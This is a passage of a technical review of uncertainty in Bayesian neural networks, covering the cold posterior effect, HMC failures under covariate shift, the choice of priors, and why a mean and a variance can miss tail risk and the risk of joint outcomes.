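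The general result concerns the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution p to the model's distribution p_w, which is the average of log p(y) − log p(y | w) over real outcomes y. (Variational inference minimises a different divergence, from the approximate posterior to the exact one.) For two weight settings w and w*, after n independent observations,

log posterior odds of w against w* ≈ log prior odds − n × [KL(p ‖ p_w) − KL(p ‖ p_w*)]

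If w* is closer to the data distribution by 0.01, 1,000 observations multiply the odds in its favour by about e^10, or 22,000. Under misspecification, the posterior therefore concentrates on the closest available setting, however far it is from the truth. In the example, m = 0 is closer than m = 1 by 50 per observation, although m = 1 would predict half of the outcomes almost perfectly. For a network, the divergence is an average over the training inputs, so the closest setting can still be badly wrong at a particular input.

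Letting the model learn the width of its Gaussian helps only partly. The best width is 1, which still assigns 38% probability to outcomes between −0.5 and 0.5. A network that outputs two Gaussians for each input would solve the problem.

Deep networks can represent almost any function of their inputs, and Wilson argues that it is often desirable for the posterior of such flexible models to concentrate. But a flexible function does not help if the model always outputs one Gaussian of fixed width. Image classifiers avoid this problem because they give every class its own probability. If their exact posteriors predict badly, the more likely causes are the prior and the assumptions about where the labels came from.

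### The cold posterior effect

Most of the evidence on this question comes from experiments that change the posterior's temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) × p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. A T below 1 gives a cold posterior, which is more sharply peaked. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and cutting the variance of a Gaussian prior to a tenth. In the first example, networks A, B and C had posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Setting T = 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the predicted probability of harm falls from 0.072 to 0.025, mostly because C loses weight.

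If the prior and likelihood describe how the data arise, the posterior at T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. The cold posterior effect is the finding that predictions are better with T below 1. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, demonstrated it on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, the two tasks of the later HMC experiment, with nearly the same networks. They used stochastic-gradient sampling and a Gaussian prior with variance 1 for every weight. On CIFAR-10, the sampler ran for 1,500 epochs and produced 27 networks to average. The comparison network, trained by SGD for 200 epochs, reached 92.2% accuracy.

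On CIFAR-10, the averaged networks predicted worse than the single SGD network at T = 1. Their accuracy and log-likelihood both improved clearly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 they predicted better than the SGD network. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors without drawing attention to it. Four papers on sampling had used temperatures from 1/5 to below 0.001, two of them at first by mistake. Papers on variational inference had given the divergence from the prior a weight as low as 0.00001 instead of 1. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1, and asked what use a more accurate approximation would be if the exact posterior was poor.

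Cooling is the opposite of what statisticians usually do about misspecification. Wenzel and colleagues cite methods that use T above 1 to make the posterior concentrate more slowly. In the two-cluster example, a warmer posterior would predict better and a colder one would become certain of 0 even sooner. The cold posterior effect therefore suggests that the usual model gives the data too little weight, whereas the model in the two-cluster example gives them too much.

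### Data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the CIFAR-10 training images, a standard form of data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues identified this as the main cause of the cold posterior effect. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared, whereas batch normalisation made little difference. They also point out that an appendix by Wenzel and colleagues already shows nearly optimal results at T = 1 for a network without augmentation or batch normalisation.

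The explanation is that augmentation gives the network more information than the likelihood accounts for. If the altered versions of an image are worth five independent examples but the likelihood counts them as one, the posterior is too wide, and T = 1/5 roughly corrects it.

Augmentation can't explain the IMDB result, because the text classifier did not use it. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the same kind of text classifier and found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tried. Only calibration was slightly better at lower temperatures. The two experiments used different samplers and different prior variances (1 for Wenzel and colleagues, 1/40 for Izmailov and colleagues), and either difference could explain why the results differ.

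Evidence also suggests that augmentation does not fully explain the effect for images. According to Cheng and colleagues, Nabarro and colleagues showed in 2022 that the effect can persist when the likelihood treats augmentation in a principled Bayesian way. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also reports that accounting for augmentation does not entirely remove the effect for some models.

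Turning augmentation off also makes the comparison less relevant to practice. Without it, the HMC networks beat SGD on CIFAR-10, but their 89.6% accuracy is lower than the 92.2% that Wenzel and colleagues got from a single SGD network with augmentation. That gap is only approximate, because the networks were not identical and the HMC runs used about a fifth fewer training images. These results show that the posterior at T = 1 can beat ordinary training when neither uses augmentation, but they don't establish whether it can do so when ordinary training includes augmentation, as it does in practice.

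### Curated labels

In *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, Aitchison (2020) attributes the cold posterior effect to the likelihood. The creators of standard image collections removed ambiguous pictures, so the remaining labels are more reliable than the likelihood implies. In Aitchison's simplified account, S people label each picture independently, and it enters the data set only if they all agree. If the network gives the label "cat" a probability of p, the probability that all S people choose "cat" is p^S. Using this as the likelihood is the same as using the ordinary likelihood at a temperature of 1/S.

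In regression with Gaussian noise, a cold posterior can be a proper Bayesian posterior for another model if one cools only the likelihood. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) notes that this is the same as assuming a noise variance of Tσ² instead of σ². Classification is harder, because class probabilities raised to a power no longer add up to one. With two classes at 0.7 and 0.3, squaring gives 0.49 and 0.09, which add up to 0.42 less than one. In Aitchison's model, 0.42 is the probability that two labellers disagree and the picture is left out. Wilson and Izmailov claimed that a simple change to the likelihood turns a cold posterior into an ordinary one, but Wenzel and colleagues rejected this claim. Aitchison's version works, but it requires information about the excluded pictures that standard data sets do not include.

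Aitchison tested the idea on galaxy photographs, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One data set contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other, curated set contained the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Each set had 2,500 galaxies for training. Lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about three on the curated set but by only about 20% on the random set. However, the curated galaxies were also easier to classify, so the result fits the broader explanation that the standard likelihood allows for more label noise than the data contain.

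A second test used about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Cooling helped a great deal with one label per picture and far less with all 50. But 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which, as Aitchison acknowledges, is nearly the same as cooling. The experiment therefore shows that the network benefits from more weight on the data, but it is weak evidence that curation explains this benefit.

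Adding random errors to the labels is a better test of the likelihood explanation. As the errors became more frequent, the cold posterior effect disappeared and then reversed. Aitchison argues that a faulty prior over weights would not produce this pattern. According to Cheng and colleagues, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) also blame the likelihood. The *Primer* reports that modelling label noise correctly removes only part of the effect.

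The effect also occurs without curated labels. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian networks in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Lower temperatures went with better performance on a set of simplified Atari games, across five temperatures and 50 random seeds.

### The prior

Wenzel and colleagues drew random weights from the prior and ran the resulting classifiers on CIFAR-10 images. A typical classifier put nearly all its probability on the same few classes for every image, which few people would consider a reasonable belief about image classifiers. But the cold posterior effect remained at every variance they tried for the Gaussian prior. The effect was stronger in deeper and wider networks, which would fit a prior whose influence grows with network size.

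Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) tried priors with heavier tails over the weights, which make very large weights less improbable than a Gaussian does. According to the *Primer*, two such priors, the Laplace and the Student-t, reduced the effect. Cheng and colleagues add that this held for stochastic-gradient sampling, but that supplementary tests by Fortuin's group with mean-field inference showed little sensitivity to the prior.

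Results in the HMC experiments also depended little on the prior. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with the heavier-tailed logistic prior. On both main data sets, every prior variance that Izmailov and colleagues tested gave better results than SGD. They suggest that very wide priors do no more harm partly because the sampled networks, though almost all may be overconfident, are confident in different answers, so their average can still be well calibrated. For some images, the probability given to the correct class switched back and forth between near 1 and near 0 along the HMC chain.

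The cold posterior effect may have several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) produced the effect with each of these three factors alone. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), the ordinary posterior underfits whenever the effect occurs, meaning that it does not fit the data closely enough. Miscounted augmentation, labels that are cleaner than the model assumes and a poor prior can all cause underfitting. The effect is therefore a useful symptom of underfitting, but it does not identify the cause in a given case.

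### Inexact inference

The remaining possibility is that the exact posterior predicts well but the samplers failed to approximate it accurately. Wenzel and colleagues checked this with small synthetic problems whose data came from the model's own prior, so that T = 1 had to be best. On these problems, their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and neither showed a cold posterior effect. On the real data sets, a T below 1 remained best at every batch size they tried. But the synthetic networks had at most three layers of ten units, and a sampler that works on those may still fail on a 20-layer network.

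Cheng and colleagues later made a broader comparison, combining four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) with seven inference methods and varying the temperature from 1 down to 10^−7. They used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, all without augmentation, and ran each combination with three random seeds.

Bayes by Backprop, IVON and a linearised Laplace approximation each use a Gaussian approximate posterior. The other four methods train several networks together and push their weights or predictions apart so that the networks do not all converge to the same solution.

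For a given method and data set, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped, even though the Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails than the Gaussian. The inference method mattered far more than the prior. The two mean-field methods showed a strong cold posterior effect and gave the weakest results even at their best temperatures. Results for the Laplace approximation were mixed. Temperature hardly affected groups of networks whose weights were pushed apart, and it slightly affected groups whose predictions were pushed apart. The groups often matched or beat SGD.

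These results show that an approximation can cause or strengthen a cold posterior effect. Cooling can partly correct the excess variance from mean-field inference at familiar inputs. But the study had no exact posterior for comparison, so how much of the effect would remain under perfect inference is unknown. Cheng and colleagues also kept the parameters of each prior fixed, and they caution that priors designed for a particular architecture might matter more.

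The HMC runs provide the most direct evidence about the exact posterior. On two small networks without augmentation, the posterior at T = 1 predicted better than SGD and deep ensembles, so exact posteriors do not always predict poorly. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) adds that Bayesian inference does not readily guarantee good predictions on new data when training examples are limited. Good results on two data sets therefore may not carry over to others.

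### Why the sampled networks failed on corrupted images

The same HMC networks did badly when the test images differed from the training images. Izmailov and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur:

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Accuracy, corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| Single network (SGD) | 83.4 | 71.0 |
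| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 78.8 |

HMC, the method closest to the exact posterior, lost the most accuracy. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) set out to explain why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Under covariate shift, the inputs come from a different distribution than in training, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In the worst case they cite, HMC reached 44% accuracy on the most heavily pixelated images, while an ordinarily trained network reached 69%.

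Their explanation starts with handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. The network multiplies each of these pixels by a weight, and the product is always 0, so the weight has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this weight is identical to its prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead pushes the weight to 0, because any other value would increase the penalty without improving the fit.

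Suppose noise gives 100 of these pixels a value of 0.5, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.3. In every sampled network, the noise adds a random input to each hidden unit, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × 0.5 × √100 = 1.5. The noise adds nothing in the trained network, because its weights for these pixels are 0.

Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't cancel the disturbance, because the units are nonlinear. A ReLU unit with an undisturbed input of 0 outputs 0, but with this random extra input it outputs 0.6 on average. In Bayesian linear regression, the positive and negative errors cancel, so the average prediction matches that of the single best setting.

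The argument extends to any direction in which the training inputs never vary, such as the difference between two pixels that always have the same value. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, have the same problem with patterns that never occur in any small patch of the training images. Noise creates such patterns, but shifting or rotating an image mostly does not. This fits the results, in which HMC did worst on noise and best on shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

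Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that in directions where the digit images hardly varied, the weights in the HMC samples had almost exactly the spread of the prior, while ordinary training gave weights close to 0. Adding noise in the 50 directions with the least variation harmed the HMC predictions but barely affected the trained network. In the 50 directions with the most variation, the two were similarly robust. These experiments used small networks and kept only 90 of the 100 samples from a single HMC chain, but the weights had the spread that the proof predicts.

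The cause is nearly the reverse of that in the two-cluster example, where the model contained no good setting and the posterior became too certain. This model does contain a good setting, since ordinary training finds one, but the data never narrow the posterior down to it. The posterior correctly reflects the lack of information in the data about these weights. The problem is the prior, which treats a pixel that was always black as if it were as informative as any other.

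Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average ordinarily trained networks, whose unused weights are close to 0. Their better accuracy on corrupted images therefore comes partly from departing from the exact posterior.

Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 improved performance under some kinds of noise but worsened it under other corruptions, and on the digits it did not help significantly on average. Heavy-tailed priors did not help either. With a Laplace prior, a convolutional network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing on digits with added fog or brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

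A prior that uses the training inputs worked better. It gives the first-layer weights the covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small number. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the weights stay close to 0. With this prior, HMC was competitive with deep ensembles in the main tests but did worse than a single trained network on images with altered contrast. The prior also requires the modeller to know which directions should not matter, and a direction that does not vary in a small data set may matter in later data.

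The posterior's uncertainty can still be useful when its accuracy on unfamiliar images is poor. Izmailov and colleagues also used each method's confidence to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, HMC scored 0.88, the deep ensemble 0.85, and a specialised detection method 0.99.

### Can vague priors give useful uncertainty?

Gelada and Buckman criticize Bayesian neural networks in a blog post they have since updated. They argue that nobody knows the right prior, that a network's uncertainty is only as good as its prior, and that the usual vague priors may be useless.

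The argument uses the fact that large networks can fit wrong labels perfectly. Take a function f that gives the correct label everywhere, and a function g that fits all the training data but is wrong on new inputs. Training a network on the real data plus some deliberately mislabelled examples could produce such a g. Both functions fit the training data perfectly, so their likelihoods are equal. If the prior also gives them about the same probability, then so does the posterior, and it doesn't clearly favour either function's answer at a new input. More training data won't help, because another g will fit the larger dataset too.

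Gelada and Buckman call a prior with this property generalization-agnostic. They suspect that the usual Gaussian priors are generalization-agnostic, because these priors give similar density to nearby weight settings, and training moves the weights only slightly whether the labels are correct or wrong. If so, the exact posterior would be useless, and Bayesian networks would work in practice only because the approximations are far from it. They describe this part as speculation.

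In a note that grew out of an earlier response to critics of Bayesian deep learning, Wilson argues that the prior that matters is the one over functions. A vague prior over weights, combined with a particular architecture, gives an informative prior over functions. For example, a convolutional network with random weights already treats a pattern in one part of an image much like the same pattern elsewhere. A network's ability to fit random labels shows that the prior allows functions that fit them, not that these functions are as probable as sensible ones. Gaussian processes can also fit pure noise, but they favour more regular explanations when these fit the data.

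Wilson also argues that solutions that generalise well tend to lie in wide, flat regions of weight space. This answers the argument about nearby weights, because a function's probability depends on the volume of weight settings that produce it as well as the density at each one. If the settings that behave like f take up 1,000 times the volume of those that behave like g, at the same density, the posterior favours f by 1,000 to 1.

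The later HMC results support Wilson's view for inputs similar to the training data. The networks had plain Gaussian priors and were sampled from much closer to the exact posterior than in earlier approximations, and they generalised better than networks trained with SGD. If the prior had given f and g equal weight, they should have done little better than guessing.

The results on corrupted images support Gelada and Buckman. Where the training data do not constrain the weights, the posterior stays the same as the prior, and the Gaussian prior gave bad predictions there. Wenzel and colleagues' draws from the prior favoured the same few classes for every image, which also shows that an architecture does not turn every vague prior into a sensible one. A vague prior can therefore be good enough for inputs like the training data but give unreliable uncertainty estimates elsewhere.

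Wilson also argues that every method makes assumptions, and that ordinary training makes a worse one by treating a single weight setting as certain. This is a reason to prefer an imperfect posterior to none, but it gives no evidence that a particular prior is good, which is what Gelada and Buckman asked for.

### Bias counted as noise

A model's uncertainty estimates can also attribute its error to the wrong source, as Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. If all the networks make the same error, their mean predictions do not vary, so the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero.

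The error then appears as noise. Suppose a network predicts both a mean and a noise variance. At some input, the true mean is 1 and the true noise variance is 0.01, but the network predicts a mean of 0.4. Its average squared error is (1 − 0.4)² + 0.01 = 0.37, so the noise variance that best fits the data is also 0.37, and 97% of it comes from bias. If every network in the group makes the same predictions, the method reports high aleatoric and no epistemic uncertainty, although a better model would remove almost all of the error.

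Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks smoothed over the oscillations. On the left, the ensemble estimated too much noise and too little epistemic uncertainty. The researchers found the same pattern on a real data set and with other methods. The networks were flexible enough to represent the curve, so the bias came from limited data and from regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. In a Bayesian network, the prior has this role.

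They also argue that the variance estimate is itself incomplete. They trained 200 networks, using 10 random starts on each of 20 fresh data sets, and compared the variation among them with the estimate from an ensemble of 10 networks trained on a single data set. The ensemble captured the variation between random starts but missed the variation between data sets. The other methods they tested also underestimated the full variation.

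A Bayesian could answer that a posterior is meant to describe what to believe given the one data set at hand, not how results would vary across others. For simple models with enough data, the posterior's spread matches the variation between data sets if the model is correct. If the model is misspecified, the two can differ, as in the two-cluster example, where the centre varied ten times as much between data sets as it did under the posterior.

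Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, on held-out data or with experts' help, and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. These estimates aren't always lower bounds, though, because mean-field inference can overstate the variance at inputs similar to the training data. Held-out data can reveal that the total error is larger than expected, but not whether the excess is noise or bias when each input has only one outcome.

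## What a mean and a variance leave out

Even with an exact posterior and a correct model, nobody can read a distribution over millions of weights. Someone has to reduce it to a few numbers, usually a typical value and a measure of spread. The argument against relying on those numbers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some decisions depend on rare extremes.
2. A typical value and a variance do not determine how likely the extremes are.
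3. In practice, researchers compute or report little else.
4. The reported uncertainty can therefore miss what matters for the decision.

Thompson and colleagues come closest to stating all of this in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*. They write that many applied problems require accurate tail probabilities, such as the chance of a 100-year flood or a multi-million-dollar insurance claim. They note that the mean and variance only weakly constrain tail-sensitive quantities, and that researchers rarely compute the full density of a network's output because it takes so much computation. They conclude that methods that assume a Gaussian can severely underestimate tail risk. But they are criticizing methods that pass only means and variances through the network, and their remedy is another Bayesian network.

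Other authors support individual premises of this argument. Charnock and colleagues warn that the mode of a skewed posterior can be unrepresentative and far from the mean, and that using only the mode understates epistemic uncertainty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe a common practice of averaging the sampled predictions and reducing their disagreement to one number. None of these works applies the whole argument to Bayesian networks in general.

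### Tails over weights, outputs, outcomes and inputs

The word "tail" can refer to any of four distributions:

| Distribution | What varies | Example of an extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Over weights | The weight setting, under the posterior | A setting far from the typical ones |
| Over the network's output at one input | The prediction that different networks make for that input | One network in a hundred predicts certain harm |
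| Over outcomes at one input | What actually happens | A record flood |
| Over inputs | The cases the system meets | A patient unlike any in the training data |

The tail of the posterior over weights matters least, because weights have an effect only through the network's predictions. Even the average weight setting can be misleading. If a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) make identical predictions, but their mean, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input.

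The spread over weights is also a poor guide to the spread over outputs. *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference* describes a linear regression on 21 bell-shaped functions in which mean-field inference was overconfident about the weights but predicted quite accurately. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026), which studies graph neural networks with a Bayesian output layer, the predictions became more certain while the distribution over the weights widened.

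Outputs can also have heavy tails when the weights do not. Suppose the total input to a ReLU unit is Gaussian across the posterior, with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. The unit outputs zero in about 98% of networks and more than 1 in 0.13% of them. Its output has a mean of 0.0085 and a standard deviation of 0.075. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would exceed 1 with a probability of about 10^−39. The sum of many such units is closer to Gaussian, but Thompson and colleagues write that a few rarely active units often dominate the extreme predictions.

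The tails of the predictive distribution depend on the likelihood as well as on how much the networks' predictions differ. If the modeller assumes Gaussian noise but real outcomes have heavier tails, the model will give extreme outcomes too little probability even when every network predicts the correct mean and variance.

### Errors at a particular input

An error is local if it occurs at a particular input and an average over inputs hides it. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 patients a 1% risk of a bad reaction to a drug, but the real risk is 0.5% for 9,900 of them and 50.5% for the other 100. The model predicts the correct expected total of 100 reactions, so it would pass a calibration check on the whole group. The average error in the predicted probability is only about 0.01, but the model understates the risk for 100 patients by a factor of about 50.

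An average distance from a more accurate reference can also hide such errors. In one of Thompson and colleagues' tests, the total variation distance averaged 0.017 over the test inputs but reached 0.064 at the worst one. Foong, Li and colleagues described another local error in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), the overconfidence of mean-field inference between clusters of training data.

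Some local errors, such as the model's wrong probabilities for some patients in the drug example, don't involve a tail over outputs or outcomes. Tail errors also aren't always local, since a model with the wrong noise distribution can have inaccurate tails at every input.

Even at a single input, an approximation with a small total variation distance from the exact predictive distribution can be wrong in the tails. If the distance is 0.001, the approximation can assign zero probability to a dam failure whose exact probability is 0.001.

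### Equal variances, unequal extremes

The premise that a mean and a variance do not determine the extremes is a mathematical fact. All four distributions in this table have mean 0 and variance 1:

| Distribution of X | Chance of exceeding 2 | Chance of reaching 5 | Average of e^X |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1, equally likely | 0 | 0 | 1.54 |
| Gaussian | 0.023 | 3 × 10^−7 | 1.65 |
| Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled | 0.020 | 0.0016 | infinite |
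| 5 with probability 1/26, otherwise −0.2 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 6.5 |

The Student t is a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the Gaussian. A value of 5 or more is over 5,000 times as likely under the Student t as under the Gaussian. The two distributions differ little at 2, so checking whether about 95% of outcomes fall within two standard deviations would not tell them apart.

The last distribution in the table has the largest chance of reaching 5 that is possible with mean 0 and variance 1. For any positive number c, (X + c)² is at least (5 + c)² whenever X reaches 5, so the chance that X reaches 5 is at most the average of (X + c)² divided by (5 + c)². Here this ratio is (1 + c²)/(5 + c)², which is smallest at c = 0.2, where it equals 1/26, or about 0.038. This is Cantelli's bound, which is 1/(1 + k²) for k standard deviations above the mean.

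These differences can change which action is best. If reaching 5 causes a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 0.0003 units under the Gaussian, 1.6 under the Student t and 38 in the worst case. A precaution that prevents this loss but uses up 1 unit is therefore worth taking in the last two cases but not under the Gaussian.

The last column of the table matters when a network outputs the logarithm of an expected insurance claim, as is common in actuarial models. The average claim is then the average of e^X, which depends so strongly on the upper tail of X that the mean and variance of X do not determine it.

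Adding skewness and kurtosis, the usual measures of asymmetry and tail weight, still doesn't determine the tail probabilities. For example, a variable could equal 5 or −5 with a probability of 0.00173 each, and otherwise 0.957 or −0.957 with equal chances. Its mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis would match those of the standard Gaussian, but it would be about 6,000 times as likely to reach 5.

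A mean and a variance are enough to describe a prediction if the shape of its distribution is known. They lose information only when the shape is unknown or wrongly assumed. In Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian prior and known Gaussian noise, the prediction is Gaussian, so these two numbers determine every tail probability under the model. For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean alone is enough because it is the probability of the event.

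### What researchers compute and report

Some methods reduce a distribution to one or two summary numbers, and others do not. Moment propagation clearly does, since it computes the mean and variance of a layer's output and then assumes a Gaussian with those values. Researchers also largely do this when they report epistemic uncertainty in classification. The single-number measures that Wang and colleagues list include mutual information (the part of the predictive entropy that comes from disagreement) and a variance summed over the classes.

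Averaging the outcome densities of all sampled networks gives a full predictive distribution, not just a mean and a variance. Sommer and Rügamer compute the predictive density this way and judge methods by its logarithm at the observed outcomes. If one sampled network gives a flood a high probability, that probability still contributes to the average. In classification, the averaged class probabilities are already the complete distribution over outcomes.

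A finite sample can still miss rare networks. If a group of networks has a posterior probability of 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 independent draws have about a 90% chance of including none of them.

The usual score, log-likelihood, is also insensitive to errors about rare events. Suppose that harm has a probability of 0.001 and an approximation gives it 0.0001. This tenfold error lowers the log-likelihood by an average of only 0.0014 per case, whereas the deep ensemble's advantage over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 was 0.09. Computing the whole density keeps information that a summary loses, but it doesn't guarantee that the tails are accurate.

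### Why the average can be enough for one decision

Defenders of Bayesian prediction have a strong reply. The posterior predictive is an average over weights, but what it averages are whole distributions over outcomes, so the result is also a whole distribution. Under the standard theory of expected utility, a single decision requires nothing else. If ℓ(a, y) is the loss when someone takes action a and outcome y follows, then

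expected loss of a = ∫ [∫ ℓ(a, y) p(y | x, w) dy] p(w | D) dw = ∫ ℓ(a, y) p(y | x, D) dy

The middle expression is the expected loss under each network, averaged over the posterior. Reversing the order of the integrals gives the expression on the right, which contains only the posterior predictive. Two posteriors with the same posterior predictive at an input therefore lead to the same action there, however much their networks' predictions differ.

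Several works rely on this result or recommend predictive distributions for the same reason. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines the best action at an input as the one with the lowest expected loss under the distribution of the outcome given that input. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review, says that comparing expected benefits and losses requires first estimating the predictive density. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) describes a scientist who measures the strength of steel without knowing how others will use the measurement. It recommends publishing the whole distribution, rather than a mean or a most probable value, so that anyone can combine it with their own losses.

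Averaging over networks preserves the tail, but summarising the result by its mean and variance can remove it. Suppose that 99% of networks predict a river level from a Gaussian with mean 0, and 1% from a Gaussian with mean 10, both with standard deviation 1. The posterior predictive, which averages these predictions, gives a level above 5 a probability of 0.01. Its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 1.99. A single Gaussian with that mean and variance gives a level above 5 a probability of 0.00026, about 39 times too low.

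This also answers part of the criticism in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) that averaging smooths out the predictive distributions and dilutes the uncertainty in the individual models. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly objects that averaging collapses diverse possibilities into a single estimate. Averaging does discard the disagreement between networks, but expected utility doesn't depend on it for a single decision with known losses.

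The reply applies to the exact posterior predictive distribution. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) prove in *From Predictions to Decisions* that if rewards range from 0 to 1, acting on an approximation instead lowers expected reward by at most √(2d), where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact predictive distribution to the approximate one.

In the example where an approximation gives harm a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, d is 0.0014 and the guarantee is 0.053. This is weak protection when the stakes are high. If rewards range over 1,000 units, the guarantee allows an average loss of 53 units, although the harm itself lowers the expected reward by only 1 unit. d is also an average over inputs, so the guarantee does not limit the loss at any particular input.

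### The same input a hundred times

The reply assumes the loss depends on a single outcome. Consider two posteriors that both give harm a probability of 0.01 at some input. In the unanimous posterior, every network gives harm a probability of 0.01. In the split posterior, 1% of networks give it a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0. Now suppose someone uses the system on this input 100 times, and the outcomes would be independent if the correct network were known.

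| | Unanimous posterior | Split posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Harm on a single use | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected number of harms in 100 uses | 1 | 1 |
| Harm at least once in 100 uses | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Harm on all 100 uses | 10^−200 | 0.01 |
| Harm on the next use, after one harm | 0.01 | 1 |

If p is the probability of harm that a network assigns to each use, the chance of harm on all n uses is the average of pⁿ over the posterior. The chance of harm on at least one use is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)ⁿ. Both depend on how p varies between networks. The outcomes are linked because the same unknown network is correct for all n uses.

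Marginal predictions cover one outcome at a time, while joint predictions cover several together. Wen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that has a one-third chance of landing tails. If the coin is known to have that bias, the probability of ten tails in a row is about 0.00002. If the coin always lands the same way, with a one-third chance that this is tails, the probability is one third. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark on synthetic data, found clear differences between methods once it scored predictions of ten outcomes together.

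Joint predictions also matter when the inputs are different. Wen and colleagues describe a film service that recommends two films to a customer of unknown type and wants the customer to enjoy at least one:

| Customer | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Type B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest average probabilities, but a customer of either type has a 13% chance of disliking both. Films 1 and 2 together almost guarantee that the customer will like at least one. The service can see this only by calculating the result for each type of customer before averaging.

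The same order of calculation works for a Bayesian network. The software has to draw a network, keep it for all 100 uses, compute the result and only then average over networks. If it instead averages the predictions for each use first and then treats the uses as independent, it will report a 0.63 chance of at least one harm for both posteriors. Drawing a new network for every use has the same effect.

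The expected-utility argument still holds if "outcome" means the whole sequence of outcomes, and Wen and colleagues prove their guarantee for that case too. But the software must then provide the joint distribution, which the marginal probabilities do not determine. Under some technical conditions, the error in the joint predictions approaches the divergence between the exact and approximate posteriors over input–outcome relationships as the number of outcomes grows. An approximation that gives good joint predictions over enough inputs must therefore capture nearly everything in the posterior that affects predictions.

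### Adding the variance between networks

Reporting the variance of the networks' predictions along with their mean would distinguish the unanimous posterior from the split one. The variance is 0 in the first case and 0.0099 in the second, so the standard variance decomposition correctly labels the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic. But other posteriors share both numbers and still differ after many uses:

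| | Moderate minority | Extreme minority |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm under each network | 0.1 for 10% of networks, 0 for the rest | 1 for one network in 1,090, 1/110 for the rest |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Variance between networks | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Harm on both of two uses | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Harm at least once in 100 uses | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Harm on all 100 uses | 10^−101 | 0.0009 |
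| Mutual information, in bits | 0.034 | 0.006 |

If each use causes harm with probability p, the chance of harm on both of two uses is the average of p², which equals the variance of p plus the square of its mean. The mean and variance are therefore enough to calculate the probabilities for two uses. The probabilities for a hundred uses depend on averages of powers of p up to p^100, which the mean and variance do not determine.

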